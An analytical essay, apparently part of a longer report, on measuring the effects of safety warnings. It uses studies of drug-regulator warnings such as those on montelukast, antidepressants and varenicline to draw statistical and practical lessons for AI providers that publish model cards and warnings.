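In *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026) used American insurance claims to track montelukast use from October 2017 to December 2022. Each month's group included roughly 600,000 to 750,000 patients with asthma who had used an inhaled medicine in the past year. The researchers measured existing use as the share of these patients with a supply of montelukast that month, including any left from an earlier prescription. New use was the rate at which patients started the drug, among those who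 had not filled a prescription for it or a similar drug in the past year.

To each rate they fitted a segmented regression, which draws one straight line through the months before the warning and another through the months after it. The usual form is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

where Yₜ is the rate in month t, T is the first month after the warning, and Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The terms mean the following:

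- β₀ is the level of use at the start of the study.
- β₁ is the monthly trend before the warning.
- β₂ is the sudden change in level when the warning arrives.
- β₃ is the change in the monthly trend afterwards.
- εₜ is whatever the lines do not explain.

Shanmugam and colleagues also adjusted for the seasons and for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the previous month's. Without the adjustment for autocorrelation, the analysis would overstate how much independent evidence 63 months of data provide.

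| | Existing use, per 1,000 patients | New use, per 1,000 nonusers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline level (β₀) | 160.0 | 5.8 |
| Baseline monthly trend (β₁) | +0.2, not significant | Not significant |
| Change in level (β₂) | +3.3, not significant | −1.7 |
| Change in monthly trend (β₃) | −0.9 | −0.01, not significant |

New use dropped by nearly 30% (1.7 out of 5.8) as soon as the warning came out and stayed down. Existing use did not drop at first, but then began to fall, and by December 2022 it was 151.7 per 1,000, about 5% below the baseline.

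### A sudden drop and a falling trend

The two results fit together if the warning mainly affected doctors who were deciding whether to start the drug. Of every 1,000 patients, about 840 were not taking montelukast, so a rate of 5.8 per 1,000 nonusers means about 4.9 new users a month. After the warning that fell to about 3.4, or roughly 1.4 fewer each month. The monthly trend in existing use fell by only 0.9. The missing new users are therefore enough to explain the whole slide, even if not one patient stopped because of the warning. (Some of those missing users would have given up the drug within a few months anyway, which is why the two numbers need not match.)

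A developer could publish a warning and see new sign-ups fall by 30% without helping the pharmacist, who already uses the software. The developer should plot new and existing customers separately.

A sudden drop is also easier to attribute to a warning, because few other causes act within a single month. A trend can change for slower reasons, such as a new competitor or a shift in medical opinion, and the estimated effect then depends on how far ahead the researcher extends the earlier trend. The 5% figure for montelukast compares December 2022 with the baseline level. If existing use had kept rising by 0.2 per 1,000 a month, it would have reached about 172 by then, and the shortfall would be about 12%. The confidence interval for that earlier trend runs from −0.1 to +0.5 a month, so the expected figure could be between 154 and 191. The researchers had 30 months of data before the warning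 and projected 33 months beyond it, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the projection.

The study was also limited to people with asthma. The FDA's advice was strictest for hay fever, where it had asked doctors to use montelukast only as a fallback. Use may have fallen further among hay fever patients.

### The overlap with Covid-19

The FDA announced the warning in the month the pandemic closed clinics across the United States. Patients usually need an appointment to start a medicine but can often renew one without seeing a doctor. So the pandemic alone could have produced the observed sharp drop in new use and little change in existing use.

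To check for this, Shanmugam and colleagues looked at other non-inhaled asthma medicines: theophylline, two drugs that work much like montelukast, and six biologics, which are newer drugs for severe asthma. None had a major change to its safety labelling during the study. After March 2020 the trend in their combined use rose slightly, by 0.1 per 1,000 a month, while montelukast's trend fell by 0.9 relative to theirs. The result was similar when the researchers excluded either the two drugs like montelukast, whose use the warning might have affected, or the data from March and April 2020.

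These checks make it unlikely that asthma prescribing collapsed overall, but the comparison is loose. About 1% of the patients were taking a biologic in October 2020, compared with about 16% on montelukast, and doctors reserve biologics for difficult cases. The main article also compares existing use, whereas the sudden drop was in new use. New prescriptions for inhaled steroids would have been a closer match, since the same doctors start patients on those and on montelukast.

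The better evidence that the warning had an effect is that new use stayed low through 2022, long after clinics had reopened. But the pandemic probably affected some of the figures. Existing use among people aged 65 and over rose by 7.8 per 1,000 right after the warning, and Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that doctors may have been trying montelukast against Covid-19.

If a developer releases a new model, cuts its price or has an outage in the same week it issues a warning, a time series cannot separate the warning's effect on use from that of the other event. AI providers will face this problem more often than drug regulators do.

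### A letter that slowed growth

Prescribers responded less strongly to a warning about mirabegron, a treatment for an overactive bladder. In September 2015 European regulators warned health professionals that it could cause severe high blood pressure, and ruled it out for patients whose blood pressure was already very high and uncontrolled. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* (Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues, 2018) tracked mirabegron's share of all prescriptions for the condition from January 2014 to March 2017 in 7,408 practices, nearly every one in the country.

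The share was about 8.3% at the time of the letter and had been growing by 0.294 percentage points a month. It did not drop significantly in the month after the letter, but its growth then slowed by 0.036 points a month, or about an eighth. These figures put the share eighteen months later at roughly 12.9%, compared with 13.6% under the old trend.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that the letter encouraged doctors to prescribe the drug, since the fitted lines give an average share of about 7.3% in the six months before it and 9.2% in the six months after. This kind of comparison hides a warning's effect when use is rising and exaggerates it when use is already falling.

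Even the better method could not show whether patients with dangerously high blood pressure came off the drug, which was the most important question, because Moriarty and colleagues had only totals for each practice. Doctors could have followed the letter fully without a detectable change in those totals. If 1% of mirabegron patients had blood pressure that high and doctors switched all of them to another drug at once, mirabegron's share would drop by about 0.08 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for the immediate change.

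Results for individual practices were no more informative. Of these practices, 133 had an immediate fall and 142 an immediate rise, about what chance would produce if the letter did nothing in its first month. Even if a warning about an AI system had no effect, its developer could still pick out customers whose use fell afterward and present them as success stories.

### Why stronger designs find smaller effects

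Ignoring earlier trends also causes errors outside drug research. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* (Soumerai, Starr and Majumdar, 2015) re-examines the 100,000 Lives Campaign, an American programme to prevent hospital deaths that began in January 2005. Its organisers announced that it had saved 122,300 lives in 18 months. National figures show that deaths had already fallen from 2.72 per 100 discharges in 1993 to 2.13 in 2004, or about 0.054 a year. Between 2004 and 2006 they fell by 0.045 a year, about the same pace as before the campaign. Several European countries nevertheless copied the programme.

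Timing can also mislead because people tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and unusually bad problems often improve by themselves, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* gives the example of a service that coordinated care for older people. Its patients spent fewer days in hospital after joining, but they may have joined just after a health crisis. Similarly, a developer that issues a warning after a bad week of complaints could expect fewer complaints the next week whether or not anybody read the warning.

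Research on psychological debriefing, a treatment meant to reduce post-traumatic stress after a shock at work, shows how much before-and-after studies can overstate an effect. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* pooled studies of the treatment. Symptoms fell by 1.78 standard deviations in uncontrolled before-and-after studies, but by only 0.05 in randomised trials, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most people recover from a shock at least partly over time, and in a before-and-after study that recovery looks like an effect of the treatment. The gap was milder but in the same direction for prescribing alerts, where 89% of before-and-after studies and 62% of trials found improvements.

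Many studies of drug warnings have used the weaker methods. Goedecke, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the impact of medicines regulatory interventions*, collected 153 studies of what regulators' actions achieved. Only 48 (31.4%) used interrupted time series regression, and 24 compared one point before the action with one after. One was a randomised trial.

Weak methods probably don't explain everything, though. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, studied 20 warnings without dose advice from Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States, using a time series for each and a comparison country or period. Prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%), far less than the 11% and 34% that Weatherburn and colleagues found for British warnings. Without the comparisons, the average fall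 was almost the same, at 6.0%.

The choice of warnings did differ. Morrow and colleagues picked theirs by rules set in advance, and the 24 drugs in their full study came from 19 classes. Many of the studies behind the British figures concerned only four classes, and journals may have preferred to publish studies of warnings that worked. The 5.8% figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of a typical warning, but it averages very different results. Before adjustment for the comparisons, these ranged from a 29% fall for the diabetes drug pioglitazone to a 5.5% rise for methylphenidate. Only five of the 20 warnings reduced prescribing by more than 10%.

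### Adding model cards on Hugging Face

The closest AI equivalent to these studies is an experiment from November 2022, reported in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes on each card, and the new cards averaged 597 words. The researchers then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

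Hugging Face was growing quickly at the time, with the number of models doubling every 22 weeks, so downloads might have risen without any new cards. Liang and colleagues therefore drew 92 other models at random from those that met the same conditions and left their cards alone. Their difference-in-differences equation was

Y = β₀ + β₁·Treated + β₂·After + β₃·(Treated × After)

where Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its own average before the change, so that a hugely popular model does not swamp the rest. "Treated" is 1 for models that got a new card, and "After" is 1 for the later three weeks. The controls change by β₂ and the treated models by β₂ + β₃. Subtracting one from the other leaves β₃, the effect of the card.

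The subtraction works only if use in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cards. It removes the effect of an event that affects both groups equally, such as a holiday, but not the effect of an event that affects only one. Three weeks of earlier data is very little for checking whether use in the two groups was changing together.

The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, with very different results.

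| Batch | New cards | Change with new cards | Change in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | Not significant |

In the first batch, β₃ was about −0.2 points, which is effectively zero. In the second, the difference was significant (p = 0.01). Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people download models then. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it is hard to see why it would hide an effect in only one batch. With only 16 models in the second batch, chance explains the difference between the batches at least as well. The two batches suggest that a good card may attract users, but they don't establish how many.

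Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and the models on the site have changed a lot since 2022. Later work on the same question has been observational. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that the median model card had 451 words for the most downloaded 10% and 234 for the bottom 80%. This does not show that longer cards increase downloads, since a well-funded team may produce both a better model and a longer card. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a randomised experiment on ordinary software, found no effect on downloads from adding signs of a package's popularity. It tested a different kind of information but shows that researchers can run such trials.

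Downloads are also a poor measure of a warning's effect. They count adoption, but a developer that warns about scanned charts wants safer use, which may reduce downloads or leave them unchanged. Wu and colleagues point out that downloads include automatic retrievals by other software, so a program that fetches a model repeatedly could add many downloads with no human decision behind them. Detailed cards also contain much besides warnings, so if a card with installation steps and code examples raises downloads, the warnings in it may have played no part. Of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues analysed, 74.3% had a section on training but only 17.4% had one on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section.

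### A worked example with a falling trend

Suppose a provider warns customers not to send scanned charts to its model, and sorts all requests by category to see whether they comply. The share of requests that contain scanned charts falls by 0.05 percentage points a week in the 20 weeks before the warning, from 10.0% to 9.0%, and averages 8.1% in the 20 weeks after it.

| | Before-and-after | Allowing for the trend |
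|---|---|---|
| Expected share without the warning | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| Observed share | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Apparent effect | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |

The before-and-after method uses the earlier average of 9.5% as its prediction. The trend method extends the earlier trend, which falls from 9.0% to 8.0% over the next 20 weeks and averages 8.5%. Customers were already moving away from scans, perhaps because hospitals were replacing paper, and this existing decline accounts for 1.0 point of the 1.4-point drop.

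The estimated effect of 0.4 points also depends on the assumed earlier trend. If the true trend was a decline of 0.07 points a week, the expected average is 8.1% and the warning had no effect. If the decline was 0.03 points a week, the expected average is 8.9% and the effect doubles to 0.8 points. Twenty weeks of noisy data might not be enough to tell these trends apart, so the provider should publish a range with its estimate.

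An average gap of 0.4 points can also come from two different responses. If customers reacted at once and their use then followed its earlier trend, the gap would be 0.4 points in every week. If they reacted gradually, the gap would grow from zero to about 0.8 points by week 20, and to about 1.6 points by week 40 if the new trend held. A provider deciding whether to replace the warning should look at the weekly graph, because the effect is still growing only in the second case.

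The share of requests that involve a particular use can fall even if that use hasn't changed. Suppose customers send 90,000 scanned charts a week out of a million requests. If the number of scans stays the same and other requests grow by 12%, the share falls from 9.0% to 8.1%. The provider should track the count as well as the share.

### What a provider could log

Drug researchers mostly work with insurance claims or pharmacy records, which show what doctors ordered but little about why. An AI provider can collect more, but the records it needs depend on how people are meant to respond to the warning.

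| Aim of the warning | Useful record | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the version | Weekly requests from accounts that used it before the warning | Where those users went |
| Do not start | Accounts that send their first request to it | Why the others stayed away |
| Avoid one use | Count and share of requests in that category | Requests that the sorting method mislabels |
| Add a check | How often users open the scan or correct the dose | Checks on paper, and clicks without a look |

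The model's developer can record only the first three. Only the software company can see whether the pharmacist opened the scan before accepting 25 mg. The two would have to agree in advance on what to count and on a shared code for the warning.

Whoever keeps the log should also record when each account got the warning and which version of the model it was using. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial, recommends the method for changes that arrive over a clearly defined period, such as an alert that appears on every screen on 12 June. If the developer instead adds a paragraph to a system card and customers discover it over the following months, the period is not clearly defined. The provider could then use joinpoint regression, which estimates from the data when a trend changed, though something other than the warning may have caused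 the change.

Errors in automatic sorting make a change in use look smaller than it is. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of scanned charts and wrongly labels 2% of everything else as scans. A true fall from 10% to 8% would then be measured as a fall from 10.8% to about 9.0%, because any real change is multiplied by 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. The greater danger is that an engineer improves the classifier in the same month as the warning, because the measured share will then jump even if users do nothing differently. The provider should freeze the classifier for the whole study or rerun the new one on the old data.

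Logs are still better than asking people how they use a system. Soumerai and colleagues cite research in which doctors overstated how well they followed guidelines by about 30% compared with audits of their work. The doctors knew what they should do and were fairly sure they were doing it.

A precise measure can also mislead if it tracks the wrong thing. In 2013 the FDA advised lower doses of zolpidem, a sleeping pill, because of its effect on alertness. Morrow and colleagues found that the total amount dispensed then rose by about 18% compared with its earlier trend and a control period. Doctors had moved to lower-strength pills, as the FDA wanted, but pharmacies were dispensing more of them. An AI provider that told customers to send shorter documents might similarly see the total amount of text rise because customers had split their long documents into many pieces. A provider that looked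 only at the total could wrongly conclude that customers had ignored the advice.

None of these records shows whether fewer patients got a wrong dose. Goedecke and colleagues found that 84 of their 153 studies measured drug use and only 42 measured health. The software company could get closer to an answer by having someone check a random sample of, say, 500 scanned charts a month, comparing each accepted dose with the original and counting the errors.

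### Releasing a warning in stages

Long time series work poorly for studying AI products. Morrow and colleagues used 24 months of data before each warning. They excluded drugs whose use had been unstable during that period, and warnings that came within six months of another major influence on prescribing. Rules like these would exclude nearly every warning about a model that its developer replaces within months.

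Randomisation avoids the problem. The provider divides its customers into groups by lottery and sends the warning to one group at a time until everyone has it, an arrangement that researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. For the chart-reading model it might work like this:

1. The provider writes down what it will count and how it will analyse the result, before it sends anything.
2. It assigns whole hospitals at random to three groups, since colleagues on the same ward will talk to each other.
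3. The first group gets the warning on day one, the second after two weeks and the third after four.
4. In the first four weeks, the provider compares hospitals that have the warning with those still waiting.
5. It then checks whether the later groups changed in the same way when their turn came.

In the worked example, the old trend would give an average share of about 8.9% in the first four weeks. If the hospitals still waiting for the warning average 8.9% and the warned ones average 8.5%, the warning lowered the share by 0.4 percentage points, and the provider does not have to guess how the trend would have continued. If the provider also releases a new model in week three, all the groups get it, so the comparison is still valid as long as the new model does not change how people respond to the warning.

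Assigning hospitals rather than individuals requires more users, because people in one hospital behave alike and each extra user there adds less information. In the earlier calculation, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who open the scan took about 290 users in each group. With 20 users per hospital and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, that number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 566 users, or 29 hospitals, in each group.

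Drug regulators have rarely tested their warnings in randomised trials. Moriarty and colleagues knew of only one, the Dutch test of an extra email reported in *The Additional Value of an E-Mail to Inform Healthcare Professionals*, and they recommend more. Few of the people in that trial answered its questionnaire, whereas an AI provider's logs would cover every account in a trial.

Measuring a warning's effect this way means some users get it late. Suppose 100 hospitals wait four weeks, the model reads 500 scanned doses a week at each, and it gets one in 1,000 wrong. That makes 200 wrong doses. If the warning would have led staff to catch a quarter of them, the delay lets 50 through. A provider that already knows its model misreads 2.5 mg as 25 mg should not delay the warning to get better statistics.

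A provider can send everyone the basic warning on the first day and randomise only the additions, such as a reminder, a second sender or an alert beside the dose. The Dutch trial used this design, and both groups got the usual letter. It measures the effect of the addition but not of the basic warning, which is a reasonable limitation when the danger is serious. Staging the basic warning itself is easier to defend when the risk is minor, when nobody knows whether the warning will do more good than harm, or when the provider cannot reach everyone at once. If its staff can phone only 50 hospitals a week, choosing the order at random is at least as fair as starting with the biggest customers.

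News of the warning may also spread from the first group to the others, especially if the developer has put the same warning in a public system card. Some of the waiting hospitals will then change how they use the system too, and the comparison will understate the warning's effect.

Privacy limits what the provider can collect. Scanned charts contain patients' names and illnesses, and some customers may have contracts that forbid the provider to keep their requests. The provider could sort each request as it arrives, add it to a weekly count and keep no copy of the text. On the pharmacist's side, a log of how often each person opens the scan also shows who is careless, and a manager may want to see it. Staff who suspect this will lose trust and click on every scan without reading it, which ruins the measurement. The software company could give the provider totals for each hospital and give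 managers no data on individuals.

The provider may also lose business if the warning works, so an outside reviewer should approve the plan, see the results as they come in, and be able to end the trial and send everyone the warning as soon as the first group is clearly safer. Hospitals should know they are taking part, though telling them exactly which notice is being tested might change how they respond to it.

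## Checking for unwanted effects

Suppose the provider's trial succeeds, and the hospitals that got the warning send far fewer scanned charts to the model. Patients could still be worse off, for any of four reasons:

- The hospitals also stop using the model on typed charts, which it reads well. This is spillover.
- They switch to a product that makes more mistakes or has weaker safeguards. This is substitution.
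- The pharmacist gives up on the software and reads every chart unaided, even at the end of a long shift. She has lost a useful product.
- Somebody reads the warning to find out what harm the model can do, so it advertises a dangerous use.

Drug researchers have closely studied spillover, substitution and lost benefits. Their research gives little guidance on misuse, because a warning about liver damage, for example, does not help anyone harm other people.

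### Antidepressants and young people

In October 2003 the FDA told doctors that, in early data, children and teenagers on antidepressants had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than those on a placebo. Different trials had recorded such events in different ways, so the agency had experts at Columbia University reclassify them without knowing who had taken the drug. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that, across 23 trials, the odds of a suicidal event were 1.71 times as high on an antidepressant as on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but most had excluded actively suicidal patients.

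The FDA announced a boxed warning on antidepressants in October 2004 and extended it to adults under 25 in 2007. It wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, but did not ask them to prescribe less.

*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and kept the 11 with designs strong enough to limit bias. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors watched patients more closely. Doctors monitored fewer than 5% of young patients as the FDA advised, both before and after the warning, according to HealthDay's *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* Seven studies found that antidepressant treatment fell by 20% to 50%. Doctor visits for depression and new diagnoses fell by 20% to 45%, HMP Global Learning Network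 reports. Soumerai and colleagues found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicide deaths rose after the warnings, and they want the FDA to reconsider the warning.

The effect spread well beyond young people. Among 55 million members of American health plans, doctors also diagnosed depression less often in adults up to the age of 89. News stories had often reported a risk of suicidal thoughts as a risk of suicide, and people still misstate the warning. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, notes that the current US health secretary wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning also covers homicidal behaviour.

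### The dispute over the antidepressant warnings

Critics doubt both that treatment fell much and that the fall caused deaths. Spielmans (2021), in *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, pointed out that antidepressant use among children and adolescents had dropped by less than one percentage point. The paper also reported that use in another data set had returned to its old level by 2009, and that children with severe problems had not lost treatment. Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues (2021), in *Response to "Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides"*, answered that fewer than 2% of adolescents took the drugs just before the warnings, so the drop was more than 30% in relative terms. They gave little weight to the apparent recovery because that data set had only three data points from before the first advisory.

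Both sides describe the same drop. The relative figure is the better measure of how doctors reacted, and it shows a strong reaction. The absolute figure matters more for deaths because it limits how many people could have been harmed by losing the drugs.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Among Americans aged 10 to 19, the suicide rate fell from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002. The paper that Spielmans was answering extended this decline past the warnings and estimated 2,365 excess deaths from 2005 to 2010. In an age group of about 43 million, that is roughly 0.9 extra deaths per 100,000 a year. The extended trend predicts an average rate of about 3.2 for that period, so the actual average must have been around 4.1, about the same as in 2002. Nearly all the excess therefore comes from assuming that the rate would have kept falling by 0.18 a year. That is a fair assumption after 13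 years of steady decline, but something other than the warnings could have ended the decline.

Deaths from accidental injuries followed their earlier trend, which supports the paper's findings because it means the change was specific to suicide. The suicide rate later rose to 7.2 in 2017. The researchers find the sharp rise after 2012 hard to attribute to one policy.

The drop in prescriptions also looks too small to explain so many deaths by itself. If the share of adolescents treated fell by 30% from 2%, 600 in every 100,000 went without treatment. For 0.9 extra deaths a year to occur among those 600, their suicide rate would have to rise by 150 per 100,000, about 35 times the rate among all adolescents. Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues reply that young people also lost other kinds of care, which would spread the deaths over a larger group.

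Suicide attempts are also hard to count. An influential 2014 study used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for attempts. Spielmans and colleagues report that two of the researchers cited in support of this measure called it a poor one. Spielmans and colleagues also find it illogical that fewer antidepressant prescriptions would lead to more poisonings, although the measure includes poisonings with other psychiatric drugs.

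The critics' best evidence comes from the trials, which show that the drugs raise the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. This supports the warning, but even an accurate warning can do harm if doctors stop treating patients instead of monitoring them. On present evidence, the warnings cut treatment sharply for at least a few years, and the only study of monitoring found no improvement. It is not yet clear whether the warnings also caused deaths.

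On 15 October 2026, the British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a similar boxed warning about suicidal thoughts for the leaflets that patients get with antidepressants. It said the warning was not meant to discourage use and told patients not to stop taking the drugs without talking to a professional. It also expects manufacturers to put a card in or on the box explaining when to seek help. These additions target the over-correction that followed the American warnings, but it is too early to know whether they will prevent it.

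### Varenicline and the cost of a false alarm

The FDA approved varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, in May 2006. It reported suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour among users in November 2007, issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. In June 2016 a large randomised trial called EAGLES found no significant increase in psychiatric problems compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December, seven and a half years after adding it.

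Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*, tracked varenicline use in the Veterans Health Administration and Medicaid.

| | Veterans, patients per quarter | Medicaid, prescriptions per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2008 | 32,581 | 109,308 |
| One year after the 2008 advisory | 10,182 (−68.7%) | 67,761 (−38.0%) |
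| One year after EAGLES | 13,199 | 141,122 |
| Highest reported figure in 2018 | 18,909 | 150,067 |

The fall was steeper among veterans because their doctors were responding to more than the FDA's advisory. After newspaper reports, a congressional committee held a hearing on why the veterans' health system was giving patients a "suicide-inducing drug". The system then required doctors to assess each patient's suicide risk before prescribing it. The Medicaid figure is the better estimate of the effect of an FDA warning alone, although news coverage reached Medicaid doctors too.

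Many veterans seem to have switched from varenicline to nicotine replacement. In the year after the advisory, varenicline lost 22,399 patients per quarter and nicotine replacement gained 17,901, or 80% as many. Nicotine replacement was a reasonable second choice, but varenicline helps more people quit.

Desai and colleagues calculated that 411,712 more veterans would have taken varenicline if use had stayed at its 2008 level until 2016. They assumed that 4.99% of those veterans would have quit smoking as a result, and estimated that the continued smoking of these 20,544 people could lead to 454 deaths.

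That estimate could be too high or too low. Use was still climbing when the advisory came out, so the researchers think their assumption of level use is cautious. But they took the quit rate and the death rate from other groups of patients, and they could not separate the effects of the FDA's warnings from those of the veterans' system's own rules. They also did not account for patients the warnings may have protected. The figure of 454 deaths is plausible, and a loss in the hundreds is more likely than a handful or many thousands.

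The FDA had little choice but to act, because it had alarming reports and the short trials could neither confirm nor dismiss them. An AI developer with a few dozen complaints about a new model is in a similar position. It can reduce the harm done if it is wrong by saying how strong the evidence is and what would settle the question.

### What happens after a regulator softens a warning

Removing a warning does not automatically restore earlier levels of use. At the end of 2018, two years after the FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning, the number of veterans taking the drug was 58% of its early peak. Medicaid prescriptions passed their old peak, but they had begun rising in 2014, when many states expanded eligibility. The EAGLES trial was also published six months before the FDA removed the box, so nobody can say how much of the recovery in either system came from the new label and how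 much from the trial.

Hormone therapy for menopause is a much larger test for unwanted effects of warnings. A 2002 trial linked one form of it to heart disease, stroke and breast cancer, and the FDA put a boxed warning on these products. *Hormone Therapy Use Nearly Doubled Since 2017* (Bartelt, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which use among postmenopausal women fell from about 27% in 1999 to under 5% by 2020. But women in the trial were 65 on average, much older than most women who consider the treatment.

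On 10 November 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone therapy. It kept the boxed warning about endometrial cancer on products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body, according to HHS's *FDA Initiates Removal of Black Box Warnings from Menopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy Products*. The new labels advise women to start whole-body treatment before 60 or within ten years of menopause. The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026; by then, 29 companies had submitted changes. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that the FDA approved three more, for oestrogen patches, on 30 October. Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on those labels. According to *From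 Established Care to Precision Menopause Medicine*, the FDA changed how it communicates the risk without new randomised evidence.

Use was already growing before then and has kept growing since. In Bartelt and colleagues' records of 163 million women, the share on hormone therapy stayed under 2% until the end of 2022, rose steeply from 2023 and reached 3.6% in April 2026. According to Truveta's *Estrogen-based hormone replacement therapy use is rising* (2026), oestrogen prescribing rose 19.1% between July 2025 and February 2026, but about four of those seven months came before the FDA's request. At Johns Hopkins, a large American health system, the prescribing rate rose from 35 to 50 per 1,000 patients during 2025 and reached 61 in early 2026. Sarnak says in *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (2026) that data ending in January 2026 cannot show the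 effect of the change.

Growth was already under way two years before the new label, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the label's effect. Much of the rise probably came from media attention to menopause and from patients who asked for treatment because of it.

Softening a warning can have unwanted effects too. In *Why the 'mad scramble' to fill hormone therapy prescriptions for menopause* (Aubrey, 2026), some patients and providers describe shortages of oestrogen patches and delays at pharmacies. In September, epocrates, a drug reference service, reported that supply had nearly doubled in a year but demand was still rising, and that the FDA attributed the demand partly to its own announcement. Truveta found no drop in the number of patches that pharmacies dispensed, so the shortages may have been limited to particular brands and places.

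### Unwanted effects of AI warnings

The evidence for AI is much thinner. Some argue that warnings could lead users to switch to other models, but nobody seems to have tracked where users go after a warning about an AI model. The worry is reasonable, because a software company can change models by editing a line of code, and anyone can download a model with public weights and remove its safeguards.

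A small amount of switching could cancel a warning's benefit. Suppose a warning makes a chatbot 20% less harmful for everyone who keeps using it, and the people who leave choose a model that is five times as harmful. If a share m of users leaves, total harm compared with before is

0.8(1 − m) + 5m

which is greater than 1 once m exceeds 0.2 / 4.2, or about 5%. A developer can reduce this risk by naming a safe substitute. Anthropic does something similar when Fable 5's safeguards stop a request and its apps pass the request to an older Claude model, so the user has less reason to look elsewhere. The substitute needs testing first. Scottish doctors who took patients off two antipsychotics in 2004 often chose another that turned out to carry the same risk.

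Warnings could cause people to lose the benefits of a tool, but the little evidence on this covers only what people intend to do. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, explicit warnings about a flattering chatbot made people slightly less likely to say they would use it again, but did not significantly reduce its influence on them. If people act on those intentions, some will give up a useful tool, while those who keep using it will be about as easily swayed as before. The researchers did not track who stopped using the chatbot or what they did instead. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about a persistent cough may see a doctor or may do nothing.

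A disclaimer could also make people trust an AI system more. In Todkar's small study, a few participants took one as a sign of honesty. In a much larger experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, explicit warnings lowered trust, so a vague notice probably carries more of this risk than a specific one. Nobody has shown that a disclaimer makes people check the system's answers less.

### Warnings that advertise a dangerous capability

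Suppose a developer discovers, months after release, that its model is unusually good at helping people break into a common type of computer system. If the developer published this in a revised system card, hospitals and software companies would know to strengthen their defences and other developers would know to test their own models, but attackers would also know which model to try.

How much an updated warning helps attackers depends on what they already know. Skilled attackers probably test new models themselves, so the warning may mostly inform less skilled people, who can do less with it. Publishing it does little harm if the developer has already blocked the dangerous requests. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't block requests, and the warning may reach defenders and attackers at the same time with no fix available. Security researchers handle similar problems by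 telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing details once there is a fix.

Users act more readily on a precise warning, but precise details about a dangerous capability are also what an abuser needs. A developer could publish the type of danger, the affected versions and the steps defenders should take, and give the test methods and successful prompts only to people who need them, but outsiders could not then check the finding.

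Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure scores vary widely, which suggests that developers disagree about how much to publish. Some developers also change their minds, as Anthropic did within days over its hidden limits on Fable 5.

No one seems to have published a count of misuse attempts before and after a card reported a new danger, so claims that such disclosures help abusers, or that they are harmless, are guesses. A provider could count the requests its safety filters flag, but it would need to leave the filters unchanged and compare the disclosed danger with similar ones it had not mentioned. Some of any increase would come from journalists and curious customers, and the count would miss people using downloaded copies.

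### Checks to run after a revision

The provider in the chart example can look for each effect separately.

| Possible harm | What to measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Typed charts sent by warned and waiting hospitals | Typed charts fall as well as scans |
| Substitution | Phone calls to fifty customers who left | Many now use a product that nobody has tested on scans |
| Lost benefit | Wrong doses per 1,000 charts, including charts that staff read unaided | Errors rise while use of the model falls |
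| Misplaced trust | Share of staff who open the scan, with and without the notice | Staff who see the notice open fewer scans |
| Misuse | Flagged requests about the danger in the card | A larger rise than for similar dangers |

The count of wrong doses matters most because it can reveal harm from any of the first four causes, but the provider can't collect it alone. Hospitals would have to include charts for which the model wasn't used, and they need a count from before the warning for comparison.

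Asking a few readers to explain the warning in their own words also helps. If a pharmacist says the software "isn't safe for children" when the warning is about scans, the provider can correct the text in a day, long before the misunderstanding shows up in the logs.

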